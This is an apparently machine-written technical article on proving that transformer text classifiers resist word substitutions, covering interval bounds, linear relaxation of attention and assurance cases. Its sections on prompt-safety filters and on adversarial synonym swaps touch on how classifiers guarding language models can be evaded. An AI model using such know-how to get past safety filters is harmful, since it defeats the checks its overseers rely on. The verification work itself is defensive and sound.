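# Formal robustness certificates for neural text classifiers and their use in assurance arguments

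## Text classifiers, certificates and assurance arguments

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or urgent or routine for a message to a doctor. Most current classifiers are neural networks, so their behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights that training fits to examples. People don't write the rules these classifiers follow and can't read them off the weights.

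A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a particular classifier assigns the same label to every altered version of a particular text in a stated set, called the perturbation set. This set might contain every version that can be made by substituting words from a list of synonyms. In regulated settings, a hospital or bank has to justify its trust in a system before using it. The strength of a certificate as evidence depends on what the proof covers and what the hospital or bank wants to claim, even though a proof looks unusually strong.

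### Two classifiers in use

Companies that offer large language models often put a classifier in front of the model. The classifier labels each user prompt before the model generates anything, and the application uses the label to block the prompt, pass it on or send it for review. Astroware AI describes one such classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). According to the company, prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless are difficult to classify because words about malware, weapons or self-harm appear in harmful requests and also in journalism, defensive security work and victim support. Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller version of the classifier missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

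Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* has a narrower task, labelling a prompt malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the topic is dangerous. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts, it caught 97.5% of the attacks in Meta's private English benchmark. Meta warns that adversaries may design attacks specifically to get past it. Developers usually respond to this risk with more testing. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the filters around the company's Claude models, the main evidence is more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Red-teamers are hired or invited to try to break the system, and their results cover only the attacks they thought of.

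The second example is a sorter of patient messages. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested a range of AI tools on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. About 8.2% of the messages described a hazard that needed attention. One usable first-stage screen missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages and raised 729 alerts, and no tool or combination was accurate enough to run without clinicians. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, reported better results in a much smaller study, with 97.5% accuracy at telling urgent from non-urgent messages, using 280 labelled messages from a single hospital system. Both sets of figures describe messages as patients wrote them and do not show whether rewording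 a message would change its label.

### From words to class scores

Many of these classifiers, including Meta's, are transformers, the type of network also used in large language models. The formulas below follow Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), which gives them for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Transformer classifiers differ from GPT-2 in details, such as where normalisation is applied, but use the same operations.

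A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table then maps each token to its embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 768 in the small version of GPT-2. The network passes the resulting sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to every vector.

Inside a block, layer normalisation comes first. It subtracts from each vector the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$:

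$$z = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Attention then mixes information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each normalised vector $z_i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

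$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output at position $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, which the block multiplies by one more matrix and adds to $x_i$. Small GPT-2 has 12 blocks, and each runs 12 of these attention heads side by side with different matrices.

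A feed-forward layer completes the block. It applies a linear map, a fixed nonlinear function and a second linear map to each position separately, and it also adds its result to the vector. After the last block, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, from a single summary vector, such as the vector at a special first token or the average over all positions. The class with the highest logit is the label. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit of any other class. If "malicious" scores 3.1 and "benign" 1.4, the margin is 1.7.

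One changed word therefore alters a query, a key and a value at once, and through the softmax it also shifts the weight on every other word. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the first paper to verify such networks, identified multiplying quantities that all vary together as a main obstacle. Plain feed-forward networks multiply varying inputs only by fixed weights. Earlier verifiers had already bounded products of varying quantities in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Shi and colleagues judged one of these methods, a step-by-step numerical search for bounds, too inefficient for transformers.

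### Why testing runs out

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) shows that replacing one word with a synonym can change a text classifier's label. An ordinarily trained classifier correctly classified a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but misclassified it when "discovered" replaced "found".

A tester could try every allowed rewrite of a short sentence, but film reviews are too long for that. Jia and colleagues allow each word at most eight substitutes. Under their rules, the median review in the IMDB dataset, a standard collection of reviews labelled positive or negative, has $10^{31}$ allowed rewrites, and the worst case has $10^{271}$. The counts are this large because the choices for each word multiply. If 33 words each have nine options (the original and eight substitutes), there are already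 about $3 \times 10^{31}$ versions. A machine that checked a billion rewrites a second would need some 300 trillion years for the median review.

Testing a random sample of rewrites is not enough, because even if a million out of $10^{31}$ are harmless, a great many of the rest could be harmful, and an attacker needs only one. A directed search is better at finding harmful rewrites, but it can fail to find any even when they exist.

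### The verification problem

Verification replaces the search by a calculation over the whole set. Write $f_j(x)$ for the logit of class $j$ on input $x$, let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for the original text, and let $S$ be the perturbation set. The statement to prove is

$$\min_{x \in S} \Big( f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x) \Big) > 0$$

The formula means that the smallest margin in the perturbation set $S$ is above zero, so no input in the set gets another label. The perturbation set and the required output together form the specification. The formula does not determine what $S$ should contain. Jia and colleagues use lists of substitute words. Shi and colleagues let the embeddings of chosen words move anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of their original values, a region in which most points correspond to no word. For a set of this kind, the certified radius is the largest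 $\epsilon$ for which the proof still works.

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method has a running time that stays manageable on every instance as the networks grow. Practical verifiers instead compute a number $L$ that is provably no greater than the true minimum. If $L$ is above zero, so is the minimum, and the verifier issues a certificate. For example, if the true minimum is 0.4, a bound of 0.1 is enough for a certificate. A verifier that computes a bound of −0.2 can't certify the classifier, even though the bound is correct and the classifier is robust.

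A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. Exact methods are both, but they require too much computation for most large networks. Methods that compute a lower bound $L$ are sound but incomplete. When they fail to certify a property, the label may flip somewhere in $S$, or the bound may be too loose to show that it does not. Ataei's main criticism of existing verifiers for attention is that they do not guarantee how close the bound is to the true value, so a weak result could be due to either the method or the model.

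### A bracket around the true figure

The natural measure for a whole test set is robust accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly in every version the perturbation set allows. Nobody can compute it directly for long texts, but it lies between two figures that can be computed.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a sound verifier has produced a certificate. Each of these texts is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy. Attacked accuracy is the share that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack has searched for a damaging rewrite. Every robust text survives every attack, so attacked accuracy cannot fall below robust accuracy. Hence

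certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy,

on condition that the attack stays inside the set that the verifier covered.

The width of the bracket matters as much as its position. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than the transformer, in three different ways and measured both ends of the bracket for each on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training of the network | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
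|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With random substitutions added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Certified training, which minimises a proved bound on the worst-case loss | 74.2% | 75.0% |

The network from ordinary training is clearly fragile, because the attack succeeded on nearly every review. For the network from certified training, robust accuracy on those reviews is known to within a percentage point. Its robust accuracy on film reviews in general is less certain, because a sample of 1,000 has a sampling error of nearly three points either way. For the network in the middle row, robust accuracy could be anywhere from close to zero to above a third, and narrowing that range would require a better attack or a tighter verifier.

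### Stability and correctness

Jia and colleagues count a review as robust only if the classifier labels every version correctly, which requires knowing the true label. Other definitions require only that the prediction stay the same. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying language models, defines a certificate by the condition $f(w') = f(w)$ for every text $w'$ that differs from the original $w$ in at most $d$ words. A prediction can therefore meet this condition even if it is wrong.

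Only this weaker property can be proved once a system is running, because live texts arrive without labels. Basu and colleagues had three physicians independently judge each test message, used the majority label, and sent the remaining splits to a senior physician. A clinic that could label every incoming message this way would not need a classifier to sort them.

A classifier can be perfectly robust and still miss every hazard. A sorter that ignores its input and calls every message routine never changes its label, so it earns a certificate for every message and every perturbation set. On the 2,000 Medicaid messages, of which 1,835 were harmless, its certified accuracy would be 91.75%, although it would miss all 165 hazards. Certified accuracy pooled across classes can therefore look excellent for a system that is useless for its purpose, so it is worth asking for the figure on hazards alone.

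Stability implies correctness only if the classifier labels the original text correctly and no rewrite in the perturbation set changes the correct label. Labelled test data provide evidence about the first condition, but only as an average over texts like those in the test. The second condition can also fail. Astroware's engineers trained their filter on pairs of prompts that share topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, one harmful and the other harmless. If a perturbation set contained both prompts from such a pair, a certificate would prove that the filter mislabels one of them.

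### Assurance arguments

Safety engineers use assurance arguments to keep premises like these explicit. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, quoted in Stroud's *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), defines an assurance argument as an artefact that links tangible evidence and assumptions to a claim through reasoning that is convincing and valid in a given context. An argument is valid if its claim must be true whenever all its premises are. The standard calls a valid argument sound if its premises are also true. This is broader than the soundness of a verifier, which depends only on the proof procedure.

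A safety case is an argument whose top claim is that a system is acceptably safe. British regulators made safety cases familiar after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore operators must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to as low as is reasonably practicable. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence for AI systems in *Annexe 5*.

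For the patient-message sorter, a minimal argument could look like this:

- Claim: no combination of the listed synonyms changes the label of this message from urgent to routine.
- Evidence: a sound verifier computed a lower bound above zero for the margin over all those combinations.
- Assumption: the network in the verifier's calculation, down to its tokeniser and weights, is the one that runs in the clinic.

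If the evidence and the assumption hold, the claim follows with certainty, but it is a very narrow claim. A clinic wants to know that urgent messages reach a nurse in time, including those that the sorter mislabels even in their original wording and those whose wording departs from the synonym list. Zhao and colleagues (2020), who propose a safety case framework for deep learning, likewise hold that proof of robustness around a given input can support low-level claims but cannot by itself justify a claim about the safety of a whole system.

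Different kinds of evidence bear on different lines of the argument. The evidence line draws on mathematical proofs about the bounds, measurements of how loose those bounds are for trained networks, and experiments with training methods that make networks easier to certify. Statistical certificates can replace the proof, but they hold only with a stated confidence. Tests of the specification check whether the synonym list covers the right sentences. Attacks and shifted data expose assumptions that the three lines above leave out. Documents from regulators and standards bodies bear on the claim itself, since they influence what a deployer has to show.

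## Proof by intervals: carrying bounds through a transformer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to compute a provable lower bound on the margin. A verifier replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. It starts with intervals for the input and works forward, one operation at a time, until it has intervals for the logits. The arithmetic is old, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a standard tool in the natural sciences for measuring how measurement errors accumulate. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues applied IBP to image classifiers, where each pixel may vary a little, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). Jia and colleagues adapted it to text in 2019, as did Huang, Stanforth and colleagues in *Achieving Verified Robustness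 to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019).

### The box around a word

IBP needs intervals as input, but a list of synonyms gives a handful of separate points. Jia and colleagues therefore enclose the points in the smallest box that contains them. Write $S_i$ for the words allowed at position $i$, including the original, and $\phi(w)_j$ for entry $j$ of the embedding of word $w$. With an underline for lower limits and an overline for upper limits, the box is

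$$\underline{x}_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad \overline{x}_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, and the allowed words were "film" at (0.2, 0.9), "movie" at (0.4, 0.7) and "picture" at (0.7, 0.3). The box runs from 0.2 to 0.7 in the first entry and from 0.3 to 0.9 in the second. It contains all three words, but also points such as (0.7, 0.9) that don't correspond to any word.

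The boxes at all positions together cover every combination of substitutes, so a single calculation bounds the model's output for every allowed rewrite of a review. This works only if each substitution swaps one vector for another. If the tokeniser splits one synonym into two pieces and another into three, swapping them changes the length of the sequence, which the boxes don't cover.

The verifier can also build the box after the embedding step. Jia and colleagues note that it can first process each word separately, as long as it takes the minimum and maximum before the network combines information from several words. In a transformer, the first layer normalisation and the query, key and value matrices all work position by position, so a verifier can compute the exact query, key and value for each allowed word and put the box around those. It doesn't need to work with intervals until it reaches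 attention.

A different problem arises when the specification allows only a few changes, say up to $\delta$ typos in a sentence. The boxes then cover far too much, because they include sentences with every symbol changed at once. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape. They take each sentence $p$ that differs from the original $x_0$ by a single substitution and move it $\delta$ times as far away, to $x_0 + \delta(p - x_0)$. The region spanned by these points and $x_0$ contains every sentence with up to $\delta$ substitutions, because

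$$x_0 + \sum_{s=1}^{\delta} (p_s - x_0) = \frac{1}{\delta} \sum_{s=1}^{\delta} \big( x_0 + \delta (p_s - x_0) \big)$$

The left side is a sentence with $\delta$ substitutions at different positions, and the right side is an average of corners of the region. The verifier passes each corner through the network's first layer, takes the smallest and largest result for each entry, and continues with ordinary intervals.

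### Affine layers and activations

An affine layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$. For this step it helps to describe an interval by its centre $m = (\underline{x}+\overline{x})/2$ and its radius $r = (\overline{x}-\underline{x})/2$. The rule in Gowal and colleagues is

$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. To see why, let $t_j$ be the amount by which input $j$ departs from its centre, so that $|t_j| \le r_j$. An output with weights $w_j$ then moves by $\sum_j w_j t_j$. This sum is largest when each $t_j$ has size $r_j$ and the same sign as $w_j$, and its value is then $\sum_j |w_j| r_j$.

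If $x$ lies in [0, 1] and $y$ in [2, 3], the interval for the output $2x - y$ has centre $2 \times 0.5 - 2.5 = -1.5$ and radius $2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, so the output lies in [−3, 0]. The inputs $x=0, y=3$ and $x=1, y=2$ reach the two ends, so the rule is exact for a single output.

Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never decrease as their input grows, so the verifier can find the new interval by applying the function to both ends of the old one. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, falls to a minimum of about −0.17 at an input near −0.75 and then rises. If the input interval includes that point, the verifier has to use −0.17 as the new lower limit.

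### Products, scores and softmax

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both vary. For two numbers $q$ and $k$ in known intervals, the verifier computes the product at the four corners,

$$C = \{\underline{q}\,\underline{k},\; \underline{q}\,\overline{k},\; \overline{q}\,\underline{k},\; \overline{q}\,\overline{k}\},$$

and takes $[\min C, \max C]$. If $k$ is held still, the product changes linearly with $q$, so its extremes lie at the ends of $q$'s interval, and the same holds with the roles exchanged. All four corners are necessary because signs can flip. Albarghouthi gives the example of [−1, 1] times [−3, −2]. Multiplying lower end by lower end and upper by upper would give "[3, −2]", which is not an interval, while the four corners give [−3, 3].

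An attention score is a dot product divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The verifier bounds each of the $d_k$ products, adds up the lower and upper limits separately, and divides both sums by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

The softmax weight on a token rises with that token's own score and falls as any other score rises. The largest possible weight therefore combines the token's highest score with everyone else's lowest:

$$\overline{a}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\overline{s}_{ij}}}{e^{\overline{s}_{ij}} + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{\underline{s}_{il}}}, \qquad \underline{a}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\underline{s}_{ij}}}{e^{\underline{s}_{ij}} + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{\overline{s}_{il}}}$$

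These limits are exact for a single weight, given the intervals for the scores. The head's output $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ is also a sum of products of varying numbers, so the verifier applies the corner rule to each product and adds the results. The residual connection adds the block's input to its result, so the verifier adds the two lower limits together and the two upper limits together.

### Layer normalisation

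Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which is an affine step, and then divides by a standard deviation that varies with the input. To bound the standard deviation, the verifier squares each entry's deviation from the mean. If the interval for a deviation includes zero, the lower limit of its square is zero. When this happens to every entry, the lower limit on the variance is also zero, and only the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the divisor above zero. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the value in GPT-2, the division may multiply a number by up to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, or about 316.

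*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives a limit of $\sqrt{d-1}$ on the size of any normalised entry, before the learned gain and bias, whatever the input. The normalised entries add up to zero and their squares add up to at most $d$. If one entry is $z$, the other $d-1$ must add up to $-z$, so their squares add up to at least $z^2/(d-1)$. Therefore $z^2 + z^2/(d-1) \le d$, which gives $z^2 \le d-1$. For $d = 768$ the limit is 27.7. A verifier can use this limit wherever it is tighter than the interval, but the limit is still very loose because the root-mean-square size of the normalised entries is about 1.

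Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by training transformers whose normalisation subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy barely changed. In a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, removing the division raised the average certified radius from about 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. They obtained both figures with bounds tighter than intervals, so plain IBP would do worse on the standard design.

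### The bound on the margin

At the end the verifier has an interval for each logit. In the worst case the predicted class $c$ has its lowest logit and some other class its highest, which gives the bound

$$L = \underline{f}_c - \max_{j \ne c} \overline{f}_j$$

Gowal and colleagues improve on this with almost no extra computation. The last layer of a classifier is affine, so the difference between two logits is an affine function of the layer's inputs. The verifier can therefore bound the difference directly instead of bounding each logit separately. Suppose the last layer receives one number $h$ in [0, 2] and computes the logits $3h + 1$ for "urgent" and $2h$ for "routine". Separate intervals put "urgent" at 1 or more and "routine" at 4 or less, so $L = -3$. But the difference is $h + 1$, which is always at least 1, so bounding it directly yields a certificate.

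### Why the result is a proof, and what it costs

Each rule is sound, meaning its output interval contains every value the operation can produce from inputs in the given intervals. Albarghouthi shows that chaining sound rules gives a sound rule for the whole chain. The input box contains the embeddings of every allowed rewrite. If the intervals before an operation contain the true values for every rewrite, so do the intervals after it, and by induction so do the intervals for the logits. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) sets out this induction in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

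The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. George and colleagues warn that a proof about the idealised network doesn't automatically hold for the deployed one, and they cite earlier work in which numerical error was enough to refute a robustness claim. A verifier can guard against this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and by also allowing for rounding in the deployed network.

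Interval propagation takes little computation because it tracks only two numbers, a lower and an upper bound, for each value in the network. An affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, one with $W$ and one with $|W|$, and Gowal and colleagues put the total at about two forward passes for their image networks. Attention takes somewhat more computation, since multiplying two intervals takes four multiplications. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how many rewrites the boxes contain. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds on a convolutional network they had trained for the purpose, while their search for damaging rewrites of the same reviews took more than three hours.

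*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an exact method that checks every corner of the region around a single query token. It covers only the first layer and at most 16 dimensions, because the number of corners doubles with each dimension.

### Two tokens, worked in full

In a small example, an attention head reads two tokens, each a single number. The first is fixed at 1, and the second, $x$, can be anything from 1.8 to 2.2. The query is 1 and each token is its own key and value, so the scores are 1 and $x$. A classifier labels the input "urgent" if the head's output is above 1.5.

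The second weight is $e^x/(e + e^x)$, which is 0.690 at $x = 1.8$ and 0.769 at $x = 2.2$. The first weight is 1 minus the second, so it lies between 0.231 and 0.310. The table compares the interval at each step with the quantity's actual range as $x$ varies.

| Quantity | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | [0.231, 0.310] | [0.231, 0.310] |
| Second weight | [0.690, 0.769] | [0.690, 0.769] |
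| First weight × 1 | [0.231, 0.310] | [0.231, 0.310] |
| Second weight × $x$ | [1.242, 1.691] | [1.242, 1.691] |
| Output (sum of the two products) | [1.473, 2.001] | [1.552, 1.922] |

The output never falls below 1.552, so the label is "urgent" for every allowed $x$ and the classifier is robust. But IBP can't certify this because its lower bound is 1.473, which is below the threshold.

The intervals are exact until the final addition, where the lower limit is the sum of 0.231, which occurs only at $x = 2.2$, and 1.242, which occurs only at $x = 1.8$. The corresponding weights, 0.231 and 0.690, add up to 0.921, although softmax weights always add up to 1. If the verifier writes the first weight as 1 minus the second, the output becomes $1 + a(x-1)$, where $a$ is the second weight. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact answer, [1.552, 1.922]. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?*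 (2022), a later verifier for transformers gains precision by imposing the same condition on the sum of the weights.

How the verifier groups the operations also affects the bounds. If it bounded the exponential, the sum and the division one after another, the numerator would lie in [6.05, 9.03] and the denominator in [8.77, 11.74], which would put the second weight in [0.515, 1.029]. That upper limit is impossible because a softmax weight cannot exceed 1. The softmax rule avoids this by treating the three operations as one.

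### Where the looseness comes from

The example lost precision because intervals record the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on each other. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a network that computes $x + (-x)$. The output is always 0, but for $x$ in [0, 1] the intervals [0, 1] and [−1, 0] add up to [−1, 1]. The same problem occurs in every transformer block, because a residual connection adds to $x$ a quantity computed from $x$. Even if that quantity partly cancels $x$, the intervals are added as if the two were unrelated.

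A second cause is the input box itself. In 768 dimensions it has $2^{768}$ corners, but under Jia and colleagues' rules at most nine of its points are words. The network may well misclassify a point that corresponds to no text, and the verifier then cannot certify the sentence, even if no allowed rewrite would change its label.

Errors also compound with depth, even in a network with no nonlinear operations. Take the matrix

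$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying $H$ twice returns the original vector, so after any even number of such layers the true range is unchanged. Interval propagation uses $|H|$, which has no negative entries, so nothing cancels. If both entries of the vector have the same radius, each layer multiplies that radius by $\sqrt{2}$, and after 24 layers the intervals are 4,096 times too wide. A verifier could avoid this here by multiplying the matrices together first, but the activations and attention steps between the layers of a real network prevent that. When Shi and colleagues ran IBP on small transformers, the certified radius shrank by a factor of between 300 and 1,400 with each added layer.

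Attention suffers most from all this. In an affine layer the weights are fixed, so doubling the input radius exactly doubles the output radius. If $q$ has centre $m_q$ and radius $r_q$, and $k$ has centre $m_k$ and radius $r_k$, the product can depart from $m_q m_k$ by as much as

$$|m_q|\,r_k + |m_k|\,r_q + r_q r_k$$

The size of each factor magnifies the uncertainty in the other, and the last term grows with the square of the radii. The same growth occurs again when the network multiplies the attention weights by the values.

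A calculation with round numbers shows how quickly the effects build up. Suppose a head reads 32 tokens, and each query and key has 64 entries, as in the small version of GPT-2. Let every entry lie in [0.9, 1.1], an uncertainty of 10%. Each product then lies in [0.81, 1.21], and summing 64 of them and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives scores in [6.48, 9.68]. After softmax, each weight lies between 0.0013 and 0.44. If all the values are fixed at 1, the head's output is exactly 1 for any scores, because the weights add up to 1, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0.04 and 14.1.

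Part of this overshoot also arises because IBP treats the 32 scores as independent, allowing one to be at its highest while the others are at their lowest. The same query enters all 32 scores, so a change in the query largely moves them together, and a shift shared by all the scores does not change the softmax output. Shi and colleagues count this dependence between positions among the main difficulties of verifying transformers.

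### When the proof fails

A lower bound on the margin at or below zero does not show whether the classifier is robust, and IBP can never prove that it is fragile. The perturbation set includes the original text, whose margin is positive, so the upper end of the margin's interval is always above zero.

A failed proof doesn't supply an attack either. The value 1.473 in the two-token example comes from a pair of weights that no $x$ produces, so there is no input to inspect.

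Splitting the input can sometimes make a failed proof succeed. If the verifier treats $x$ in [1.8, 2.0] and $x$ in [2.0, 2.2] separately, the lower limits on the output are 1.511 and 1.694. Both exceed 1.5, so the two proofs together certify the classifier. For real text this soon becomes impractical, since halving the interval for every entry in one word's box in a 768-dimensional network produces $2^{768}$ pieces.

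Running a stronger verifier on the same cases shows how often IBP fails because its bounds are loose. George and colleagues tried 30 robustness problems on networks that recognise handwritten digits. IBP proved none of them. Linear relaxation bounds each nonlinear operation between two linear functions, which keeps part of the dependence on the input. It proved 6 of the problems with every step checked in Lean, and a more optimised version running outside Lean reported 13. So at least 6 of the 30 IBP failures, and probably 13, came from loose bounds, while the other 17 remain undecided.

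Jia and colleagues also used ordinary training for an attention-based model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Its certified accuracy was 1.4% and its accuracy under attack was 40.3%. Where the attack failed but the prediction wasn't certified, the model may still not be robust, because an attack can miss a change that works. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight on which a standard attack, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found nothing, while exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a two.

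## Tighter proofs for attention, and their theoretical limits

Linear relaxation keeps part of the dependence between values in the network that interval bounds ignore. For each value, the verifier finds two linear functions of earlier values, a lower and an upper bound that hold for every input in the perturbation set. Shi and colleagues built their transformer verifier by adding rules for attention to CROWN, a 2018 linear relaxation method for plain feed-forward networks.

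### From the margin back to the input

The verifier starts with the margin and works backwards. Suppose it has shown that the margin is at least $\lambda \cdot y + \delta$, where $y$ is the vector of numbers in some layer. If $y = Wx + b$, it substitutes and gets a bound in terms of the layer before:

$$\lambda \cdot y + \delta = (\lambda W) \cdot x + (\lambda \cdot b + \delta)$$

This step is exact. At a nonlinear function, the verifier bounds the function between two lines over its input interval. The exponential curves upwards, so the chord through its endpoints lies above it and any tangent lies below it. The verifier replaces $\lambda$ with the lower line where its coefficient is positive and with the upper line where it is negative, so the result is still a lower bound.

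The softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, and if the linear lower bounds on those exponentials let the sum reach zero, the quotient would have no upper bound. Shi and colleagues prevent this by using tangent lines that touch the exponential curve less than one unit above the lower end of its input interval. They need to know that interval before they can draw any lines, so they run a backward pass for each layer in turn, starting with the first.

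When the bound reaches the input, the verifier turns it into a number. If the embedding $x$ of one word may move up to a distance $\epsilon$ from $x_0$, measured in the $p$-norm, then

$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} (\lambda \cdot x + \delta) = \lambda \cdot x_0 + \delta - \epsilon \|\lambda\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The $q$-norm is called the dual of the $p$-norm. For example, if $\lambda = (3, -4)$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and distance is Euclidean, then $p$ and $q$ are both 2, $\|\lambda\|_2 = 5$, and the bound drops by 0.5. If each coordinate may instead move by 0.1 independently, $p$ is infinite, $q$ is 1, and the bound drops by 0.7. When several words may change, the verifier subtracts one such term for each. Lists of synonyms are simpler to handle because a linear function adds up separate contributions from each position. The verifier can take the lowest contribution among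 the allowed words at each position, so points of the box that match no word no longer matter at this step.

Applying the matrix $H$ twice returns the original vector, but in the earlier example the intervals became 4,096 times too wide after 24 layers. Backward substitution instead multiplies $H$ by $H$, obtains the identity matrix, and gives the exact range. In a real network, the nonlinear functions between the layers make the cancellation incomplete.

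### A forward pass through attention

Attention makes this procedure computationally demanding, because every output position depends on every input position. For a text of $n$ tokens and a network of $m$ sublayers, a purely backward method computes on the order of $m^2n^2$ coefficient matrices.

Shi and colleagues therefore propagate bounds forward inside attention. They write the queries, keys and values as linear functions of the embeddings of the words that may change, then combine these functions step by step into linear bounds on the head's output. When a backward pass from a later layer reaches the attention layer, it substitutes these bounds, which are already in terms of the input, and stops there. This reduces the number of matrices to the order of $m^2n$. On a small classifier of Yelp reviews, it cut the time from 140 to 26 seconds and reduced the average certified radius by only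 about 0.1%. A fully forward version took 12 seconds but reduced the radius by more than a third. Its bounds are looser because forward propagation uses $|W|$ where the backward pass uses $W$, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel.

The saving is greatest when few words may change, because each linear function in the forward pass has a block of coefficients for every word that may change. Synonym specifications usually let most words change, so the saving is smaller for them.

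### Four planes around a product

The new difficulty in attention is the product $xy$ of two varying numbers. Suppose $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Then $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \ge 0$ gives a plane that lies below $xy$ on the whole rectangle, and the other three pairs of edges give three more planes:

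$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$$

$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$$

For $x$ and $y$ both in [0.9, 1.1], the first lower plane is $0.9x + 0.9y - 0.81$. Its largest error is 0.04, at the corner where $x = y = 1.1$. The interval bound, a constant 0.81, is 0.40 too low at the same corner.

Shi and colleagues proved that the two lower planes have the same average error over the rectangle, and that no other plane below the product has a smaller one. The two upper planes also have the same average error as each other. Shi and colleagues used the left-hand plane of each pair throughout.

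These rules are enough to certify the two-token example that defeated IBP. The second token $x$ lies in [1.8, 2.2], the head's output has to stay above 1.5, and IBP could only show that it stays above 1.473. Over this range, a tangent shows that the first attention weight is at least $0.6622 - 0.1966x$, and a chord shows that the second is at least $0.3365 + 0.1964x$. The first lower plane then shows that the second weight times $x$ is at least $1.0435x - 0.6363$. Adding the two contributions gives

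$$\text{output} \ge 0.8469x + 0.0259$$

which is lowest at $x = 1.8$, where it equals 1.550. The true minimum is 1.552. Most of the improvement comes from writing everything in terms of the same $x$, so the verifier can no longer combine a first weight from $x = 2.2$ with a second weight from $x = 1.8$.

### Choosing between the planes

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that a proof's success depends on the error at the one input where the margin is smallest, so a small average error doesn't necessarily help. Nobody knows that input in advance, so they leave the choice of plane open and optimise it for each proof.

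Their two families of planes are easier to compare after a change of coordinates. Let $m_x$ and $r_x$ be the midpoint and half-width of the interval for $x$, and likewise for $y$, and put $s = (x-m_x)/r_x$ and $t = (y-m_y)/r_y$, which both run from −1 to 1. Then

$$xy = m_x m_y + m_y(x-m_x) + m_x(y-m_y) + r_x r_y\, st$$

Only the last term is nonlinear, so the task is to bound $st$ from below. The two lower planes become $-1-(s+t)$ and $-1+(s+t)$. Interpolating between them gives

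$$st \ge -1 + \alpha(s+t), \qquad -1 \le \alpha \le 1$$

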